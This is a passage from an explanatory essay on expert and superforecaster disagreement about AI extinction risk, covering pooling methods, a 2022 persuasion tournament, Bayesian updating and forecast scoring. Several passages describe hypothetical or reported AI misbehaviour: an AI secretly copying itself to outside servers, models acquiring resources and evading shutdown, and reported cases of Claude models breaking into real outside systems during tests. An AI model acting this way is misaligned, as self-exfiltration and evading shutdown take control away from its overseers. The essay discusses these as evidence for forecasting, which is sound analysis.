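The case for the geometric mean is that evidence multiplies odds, so averaging this way amounts to averaging the experts' evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that it is exactly right in some situations, such as when two reports repeat the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that it gives substantial weight to experts who assign a low probability. That weight can be excessive. If one person answers 0, the pooled figure is 0 whatever everybody else thinks, and seven of the tournament's forecasters answered 0 for AI-caused extinction.

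Both methods go wrong when people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two doctors agree that a patient with a certain cough has a 20 percent chance of pneumonia (odds of 1 to 4). One sees an X-ray that multiplies the odds by 4 and estimates 50 percent. The other sees a blood test that multiplies them by 2 and estimates 33 percent. If the two tests are independent, the combined odds are 8 to 4, or 67 percent, which is higher than either doctor's estimate, so no average of the two could produce it. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue more generally that a weighted average doesn't pool the forecasters' information.

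Forecasters often extremize, which means pushing a pooled probability further from 50 percent. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites work showing that the plain average of forecasts is usually not extreme enough. Extremizing has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for a similar kind of average, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt.

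For AI catastrophe, extremizing is risky. A strong version multiplies the two groups' odds, which turns 0.12 percent and 20 percent into 0.03 percent, lower than either group's estimate. This happens because the method takes 50 percent as the starting point, so an estimate of 20 percent counts as evidence against catastrophe. If both groups had started from 1 percent, an estimate of 20 percent would be strong evidence for catastrophe, and combining the two estimates in the doctors' way would give 2.9 percent. Nobody knows what starting point either group had, or whether they shared one.

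Past forecasting tournaments can't settle how far to move toward people who disagree. Karger says most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20 and 80 percent, where the choice of method matters much less than it does for unlikely outcomes. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, because both could be too high or both too low.

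### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the largest test of whether informed people move toward each other when they disagree. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other catastrophic risks. The organizers spent about six months writing definitions so that people who disagreed would be answering the same question. For instance, they defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000.

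The tournament had four stages. Participants made their first forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their answers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

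The organizers paid prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. They also set money aside for accurate short-run forecasts, to be paid in 2024 and 2030. But they could not pay anyone for being right about extinction in 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had discussed this problem of slow feedback before the tournament began. To address it, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what a group of superforecasters or experts will say.

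Karger describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public that supports the method. One third had no incentive, one third earned money for accuracy, and one third for predicting superforecasters' answers. On short-run questions, both paid groups beat the unpaid one and did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right, because it shows only that those people understood what others thought.

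The table gives the final median answers. The experts in the AI rows are AI specialists.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year, before 2100 | 25% | 2 to 3% |
| Year when advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |
| Year by which AI has written three New York Times bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
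| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, by 2100 | 0.004% | About the same |

The two groups agreed about asteroids, for which there is a long record, and their forecasts of when AI would reach two milestones were only 12 to 14 years apart. They disagreed about what would happen afterward. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that when the organizers later told superforecasters to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, their median for AI-caused extinction rose only to 1 percent.

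Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially moved the other, but both groups did lower their forecasts on AI. Before anyone saw other people's forecasts, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.5 percent. By the end, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

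All of that narrowing came from the experts. They finished close to 3.25 percent, the plain average of the two starting figures, which is roughly where both groups would have ended up if they had followed the equal weight view. The superforecasters moved slightly away from that average. The experts weren't necessarily deferring, though. Karger thinks news during those months may have made them less worried, and about half of all the experts dropped out, which makes the first and last medians harder to compare. When the organizers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

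### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that an event of about an hour changed people's answers to a questionnaire. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in the questionnaire both before and after.

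Their median estimate rose from the 40–60 percent bracket to the 60–80 percent bracket. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because the questionnaire offered only seven brackets and 54 of the 89 people chose the same one both times. Another 29 chose a higher bracket the second time, and 6 chose a lower one. The mean, calculated from the middle of each bracket, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

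| How much people had heard about AI risk before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Unlike a single survey, asking the same people twice shows that their answers changed over the evening, but it doesn't show why. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or none, and people who have just listened to an hour of warnings may feel they ought to give a higher number. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and if they were less persuaded than the rest, the true shift was smaller than the measured one. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so we don't know whether the effect lasted.

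The study also can't show how a skeptical audience would react, because the participants had chosen to attend and their median answer was already around 50 percent at the start. The pattern by familiarity is more informative, although the result for experts depends on only two people who changed their answers.

### Why so few people moved

Newcomers have more to learn from an hour of argument than specialists do. Many tournament participants had already heard the main arguments on AI, and people who have taken an argument into account have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again. A debater facing an informed opponent should therefore look for facts the opponent hasn't seen. Persuading a newcomer is easier, but it is weaker evidence that the argument is good, because the newcomer may not know the best replies.

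Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, suggesting that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run. If they are right, debaters should ask opponents for predictions that can be checked within a year or two. The explanation could apply equally to skeptics, who also face no test of their forecasts for 2100.

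Others blame the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the organizers spread the discussion over 59 questions when he wanted to concentrate on a few cruxes. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies to his comments. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates more.

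McCluskey's main success supports this. One participant saw a great mystery in how an AI could understand causality, so McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. The participant then accepted that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey had found a specific belief behind their disagreement, though he suspected there were several more. Still, a better format is unlikely to be enough, since participants in the later adversarial collaboration had weeks to discuss only AI and barely converged.

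Some arguments failed because they relied on authority. Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and superforecasters replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. An expert who cites Ord is asking others to defer to Ord, which they will do only if they already consider him reliable. Explaining Ord's reasons would have given the superforecasters something to assess.

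If the underlying disagreement is about whether the world is fragile, evidence about AI will do little to resolve it. Two people could agree that AI will outperform humans at most work by 2050 and still disagree about whether governments would notice a disaster coming and stop it. They might make more progress by discussing how well institutions handled past shocks, such as pandemics and financial crises.

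### Reporting two numbers

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 33 percent, far above either group in the tournament. After considering the result, he lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent. Averaging his original estimate equally with the experts' 3 percent would have given 18 percent, or 11 percent using the geometric mean of odds.

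Alexander moved less because he had seen some of the skeptics' arguments in McCluskey's account and thought they were poor. This is close to what Kelly recommends, since Alexander gave weight both to the disagreement and to his own judgment of the arguments. It also has the weakness of Kelly's view, because a superforecaster who thought Alexander's arguments were poor could use the same reasoning to stay at 0.38 percent.

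Alexander also considers keeping one estimate based on his own reasoning and acting on another that allows for other people's opinions. One advantage is that this prevents double counting. If he reports 22 percent after moving toward the experts, and somebody then averages that with their figure, the experts' opinion counts twice. Nadia could avoid this by publishing both numbers, 5 percent from her own reading of the evidence and perhaps 3 percent after allowing for her colleague's reply.

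## Revising a probability as evidence arrives

Nadia and her colleague could stop arguing and wait for new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, this could bring them closer together or push them further apart, even if both respond to the evidence sensibly.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

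The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose testers catch a popular AI system secretly copying itself to outside servers. Two debaters agree that such a discovery has a 50 percent chance if an AI catastrophe is coming and a 5 percent chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 10.

The skeptic starts at 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999. The discovery changes the odds to 10 to 999, which is about 1 percent. The worried debater starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The same discovery changes those odds to 10 to 4, which is about 71 percent. The table adds three more discoveries, each with the same likelihood ratio.

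| Discoveries so far | Skeptic | Worried debater | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 71.4% | 70.4 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 96.2% | 87.1 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.6% | 49.6 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.96% | 9.0 |

The first discovery more than triples the gap between the two debaters' probabilities, although both updated correctly. It raises their odds by the same factor, and the worried debater's odds are about 250 times the skeptic's in every row. So the skeptic isn't being stubborn, though a probability of only 1 percent after such an alarming discovery might look that way to an onlooker.

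Each discovery has to be separate evidence. A second newspaper report about the same discovery would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because it would be almost as likely whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

Reassuring evidence instead narrows the gap between this pair. If they saw something ten times more likely in a safe world than in an unsafe one, the skeptic's probability would fall to 0.01 percent and the worried debater's to 2.4 percent, leaving them about 2.4 percentage points apart.

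### The average of a person's later estimates

Suppose someone whose credence in catastrophe is 10 percent is waiting for a test result. She sees a 20 percent chance of an alarming result, which would raise her to 30 percent. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 10 end in catastrophe. The alarming result appears in 20 futures, and 6 of those end in catastrophe. The remaining 4 catastrophes fall among the other 80 futures, so without the alarming result her credence must drop to 5 percent:

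0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.

This is the reason for the rule that Tom's two possible estimates followed, that a person's later credences must average to the present one.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. That person can be 99 percent sure of becoming more confident, but only by one point. There is also a 1 percent chance that their confidence will drop 99 points, to 0, so the expected change is zero.

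The rule also limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. A person should see at most a 1 in 2 chance that their credence will ever double, and at most a 1 in 10 chance that it will ever rise tenfold. A skeptic at 0.1 percent should therefore be at least 90 percent sure of never reaching 1 percent. The same limit applies to someone almost certain of catastrophe, who at 99.99 percent should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever dropping to 99 percent.

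### Expecting to be more worried later

Carlsmith thinks people break this rule when they consider future AI systems in the abstract and expect to feel differently about the real thing. His example, from 2023, was GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She puts the risk of doom at 20 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, for a total of 18 percent. But when she meets a scary smart GPT-6, she is frightened and raises her estimate to 50 percent. If that reaction is reasonable, her total should have been 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent, from the start.

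The inconsistency could cost her money, if anyone could collect on such a bet. Before GPT-6 comes out, she agrees to sell a ticket for $30 if the model proves scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in the event of doom, and she expects to value it at $20 when she sells it. But once GPT-6 proves scary smart, she values the ticket at $50 and still has to sell it for $30.

People can make the same mistake about expert opinion. Carlsmith imagines a skeptic who will keep his probability of doom below 0.1 percent until the argument for it appears in a leading scientific journal. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a paper, and it would raise his probability above 1 percent, that possibility alone should put him above 0.1 percent now.

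Fear can be a poor guide, so a passenger who knows he will panic on the plane shouldn't raise his estimate of a crash while he is still at home. Carlsmith accepts this objection, but generally trusts his later self, who will know more about the technology. He adds that anyone who defers to a more frightened later self must also defer to a calmer one. The rule implies that a person who expects to endorse the later estimate has no good reason to wait before adopting it, but it doesn't establish which reaction is right.

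If a bad experimental result would raise a person's credence in catastrophe, the absence of that result has to lower it, at least slightly. Some people nonetheless want evidence to count in only one direction. Carlsmith recalls a 2018 conversation in which someone worried about AI said he would accept experimental results as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort.

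### When worry can rise predictably

Someone who thinks doom unlikely will usually expect to become less worried as evidence comes in. Carlsmith describes an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. A passenger on a boat going down a river thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8 percent. She should be 80 percent confident that she will pass the one-mile mark without seeing a sign and become more worried.

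Her estimate of the risk would then rise only to 10 percent. If she passed the mark and raised her estimate to 50 percent, the missing sign couldn't explain the increase. Similarly, learning that dangerous AI systems were feasible should have raised Carlsmith's original 5 percent estimate only to about 8 percent.

### What a crux is worth

A good crux is a question whose answer would change someone's credence a lot and could plausibly go either way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compares cruxes using two measures. *Value of information* is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. *Value of discrimination* is how much two people can expect the answer to reduce their disagreement.

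The woman waiting for the test result can serve as an example of value of information. When her credence moves from q to p, the formula for what she has learned is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Moving from 10 to 30 percent scores 0.154, and moving from 10 to 5 percent scores 0.017. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or 0.044. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score an average of 0.325, the maximum. On average, she would therefore learn about 14 percent as much from the test result as from a perfect answer.

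The formula uses logarithms because Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. It also weights each change by its probability, so a terrifying event can be a poor crux if people think it is very unlikely. The skeptics in the study said that two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, would raise their estimate more than tenfold, but they thought such disasters so unlikely that the formula gave the question almost no value.

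### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute developed these measures for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The collaboration ran in April and May 2023, after Karger and colleagues had found that forecasts changed little during the 2022 tournament. *Risk Analysis* published a journal version in December 2025.

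The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The organizers found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 ideas. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of the resulting questions and an hour forecasting each of four.

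The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
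| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 (median) | 1% | 32% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six lowered theirs because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another went from 65 to 55 percent after deciding that AI was more likely to take over without causing extinction. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

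The groups seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other had stated them. Still, some participants complained that their opponents had missed the point, and summarizing an argument is easier than seeing why someone finds it convincing.

### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, but the median skeptic's estimate would stay the same. The median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1 percent if the median superforecaster from the tournament reached 5 percent.

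This may be reasonable rather than conformist, since a careful colleague who becomes much more worried has probably seen something convincing. But the result does mean that news about one side's experts would often fail to persuade the other side, and could even widen the gap. One concerned participant, whom the organizers call Riley, put the risk at 30 percent and thought there was an 80 percent chance that the alignment researchers would not halve their estimates. If they didn't, Riley's estimate would rise to about 34 percent, while that of a skeptic called Claire would stay at one in a billion.

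Participants also disagreed about whether the same evidence should raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 said the risk would be higher if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2070, eight said it would be lower, and four said it would be the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

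Several popular topics had no value as evidence for the median member of either group. These included whether US economic growth averages at least 4 percent a year to 2030 and whether the US government requires companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

### The best crux and a gap of 22.7 points

The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's value with a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

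| | Chance of such a finding | Risk now | Risk with the finding | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 points apart. A finding would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and no finding would narrow it to 19.2. To average the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which puts the chance of a finding at 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then

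0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points.

That reduces the gap by 1 point, or between 4 and 5 percent. The project's own measure, which compares forecasts on a logarithmic scale, gives 5.35 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, which they seem to have calculated by subtracting 5.35 percent from the original 22.7.

Even this modest figure depends on whose probability one uses. With Yael's 31.5 percent chance of a finding, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her credence to fall on average and Blake's hardly moves. The gap shrinks in the calculation only because the compromise probability makes a finding less likely than Yael thinks.

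Most of the hoped-for agreement would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing. If evaluators did find something, the median skeptic would move from 0.1 to 1 percent, but that skeptic put the chance of such a finding at only 1 percent. The concerned participants disagreed about what a finding would mean. One would raise their estimate by 10 percentage points because powerful AI would be arriving sooner, while another would be slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it.

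### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

The METR question has four years left. METR's October 2026 review attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities. That suggests the answer is still no, although a model could have all three abilities in the question and still be unable to cause a catastrophe.

Other evidence points toward a yes on one part of the question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Breaking into other people's systems is one way to acquire resources, but a full yes also requires that models be able to copy themselves and evade shutdown.

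Evaluators could disagree about what counts as evading shutdown. A model that rents servers from several companies, so that one copy survives when another goes down, might qualify. Breaking into a secure data center and running there undetected would be much harder. If 2030 ends without a finding, Yael's probability should be about 19 percent, unless something else has changed it.

Another of the project's questions was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The concerned group's median forecast was 10 percent and the skeptics' was 20 percent. The answer already appears to be yes. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved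 math's most famous problem*. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists.

Both groups of participants expected that an AI solving such a problem would surprise them but not make them much more worried. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20 percent if AI solved one and about 24 percent if it didn't. The skeptics' median was 0.12 percent if it did and 0.10 percent if it didn't. Carlsmith's argument gives a reason to doubt these forecasts, because in 2023 the participants had to imagine how seeing such a proof would feel.

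The project found direct evidence that these conditional forecasts were unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two growing AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on almost the same question, it was 17 percent, so the disasters now lowered their estimate of the risk instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

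### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics (median) | Concerned group (median) |
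|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' first three figures add up to almost 40 percent instead of 30 because medians of separate answers don't have to add up.

The longer period explains less of the agreement than it seems to. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduced the ratio to 1.3. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about whether AI would do something as extreme as wiping out humanity, rather than whether it would do great harm.

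The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics put the probability at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88 percent. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

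### Trust in arguments with many steps

Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. The skeptics thought extinction required a long chain of things to go wrong, and such chains rarely happen as theorists expect. The concerned group thought a long chain of things had to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics found it extraordinary to claim that AI would end a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

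Under Bayes' rule, the concerned group and the skeptics gave the same theoretical argument different likelihood ratios. If a panel of experts chosen by the concerned group agreed that someone had solved alignment in theory, that group's median risk estimate would fall to 2 percent, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.1 percent. Many skeptics had seen persuasive theories fail and thought that a clever argument for doom was almost as likely to exist in a safe world as in a dangerous one. Demonstrations of AI seeking power would change their estimates more than theoretical arguments would.

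The project had only 22 participants, chosen for their disagreement, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. Members of each group also disagreed with one another about many of the cruxes.

### Scientists who worked with their opponents

Other adversarial collaborations give some idea of how much to expect participants' beliefs to change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects on subjects such as memory, prejudice and consciousness. About 34 percent reported that their beliefs had changed, 24 percent that they hadn't, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Few abandoned their original theory. More often, they learned when their own prediction held and when their opponent's did.

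A third is probably too high for adversarial collaborations in general. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had led to publication or was close to it. Scholars who had given up on working with their opponents didn't respond.

By a loose standard, the AI participants did better, since 15 of the 22 changed their estimates for reasons other than a typo, and 11 of those 15 moved toward the other group. But the medians remained about 20 points apart. The scientists had the advantage that they could design an experiment together and look at the results, while most of the questions about AI won't have answers until 2030.

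## Whether estimates of rare catastrophes can be tested

When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can grade the forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that compares a stated probability with what happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)².

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

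log score = −ln(probability given to what happened).

A lower score is better under both rules. Both are "proper", which means forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. The table applies both rules to forecasts of 0.1 percent and 1 percent.

| | 0.1% forecast | 1% forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if nothing happens | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
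| Brier score if the event happens | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.018 |
| Log score if nothing happens | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Log score if the event happens | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

If nothing happens, the Brier score barely separates a forecast of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. It measures errors in percentage points, so forecasting 0.1 percent when the true chance is 1 percent adds the same penalty on average as forecasting 50 percent when the true chance is 50.9 percent. The log score penalizes the first mistake about 87 times as heavily as the second. Karger and colleagues recommended it for tournaments on existential risk partly for this reason. The log score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 percent if the event happens.

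### 330 times when nothing happens

A better formula can't make up for a shortage of events. Each time nothing happens, the likelihood ratio in favor of the lower forecast is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of non-events needed to favor it by 20 to 1 is therefore

ln(20) / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905 ≈ 330.

If the true chance were 1 percent each time, 330 non-events in a row would have a probability of less than 4 percent. A single event would favor a 1 percent forecast over a 0.1 percent forecast by 10 to 1, enough to offset the evidence from about 254 non-events. By comparison, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that it takes roughly 100 ordinary questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one.

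The 330 non-events also have to be independent. A thousand people's forecasts of the same catastrophe can be checked against only one outcome. If the two forecasts were for the risk in each year, the test would take more than three centuries, and the risk would hardly stay the same for that long. Researchers could instead test a forecaster on hundreds of unrelated rare events, such as dam failures and bank collapses. That would show how well she handles small probabilities, but not whether she understands AI.

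Extinction creates a further problem because forecasts of it can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best. Anyone who cares only about their published score should therefore say 0 percent, even under a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty.

After a disaster that leaves survivors, people are tempted to judge forecasters by that event alone, which can favor those who exaggerate the risk. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation. It compares a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who adds a large constant to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the good forecaster. Over only the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16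 against 1.35. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an AI disaster, people would probably celebrate whoever had the highest p(doom), without asking how many other disasters that person had predicted.

### Accuracy on short-run questions

Long-run forecasts are hard to test, so one substitute is to see who does well on questions that resolve soon and trust those people's forecasts about 2100. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

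Every group underestimated AI's performance, and superforecasters underestimated it most. The table shows the probability each group gave to the level AI reached.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
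| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely events are very informative when they happen. If these four results were independent, together they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single result, and each one alone favors the experts by only 2 to 1 or 4 to 1.

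Expecting fast technological change made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology, where experts did worse than superforecasters on two questions. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were further off.

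Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the educated members of the public who answered them. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecast, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple formulas. Such formulas wouldn't help predict an AI catastrophe, which would be a sharp break from the trend.

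The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, so neither skeptics nor worried participants can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. But this isn't strong evidence that skill is irrelevant to long-run forecasts, because there were only 38 questions and participants were so similar in accuracy that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

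### Faster progress and the size of the risk

More recent forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

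The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

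Todd chose which forecasts to review, and some of his own were informal remarks rather than probabilities. Still, he includes predictions that held up, such as most forecasters' expectation that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

People who underestimated AI have not necessarily underestimated its danger. A probability of catastrophe depends on both how likely powerful AI is and how likely it is to end in disaster, and benchmark scores are mainly evidence about the first. The tournament's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI-caused extinction only from 0.38 to 1 percent when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. By their own reasoning, even if they were completely wrong about the timing, their original estimate would be less than three times too low.

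That conditional estimate could also be wrong. Someone who thought Olympiad gold was almost impossible by 2025 may misunderstand how AI works, which is a reason to trust their view of its dangers less. But that mistake doesn't show whether their estimate of those dangers is too low or too high. And the small economic effects so far suggest that AI's abilities can jump without quickly causing an equally large change in the world.

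### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring grades people on how well they predict others' forecasts, so they can be scored without waiting for the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to try to forecast accurately, the best strategy is to do the same.

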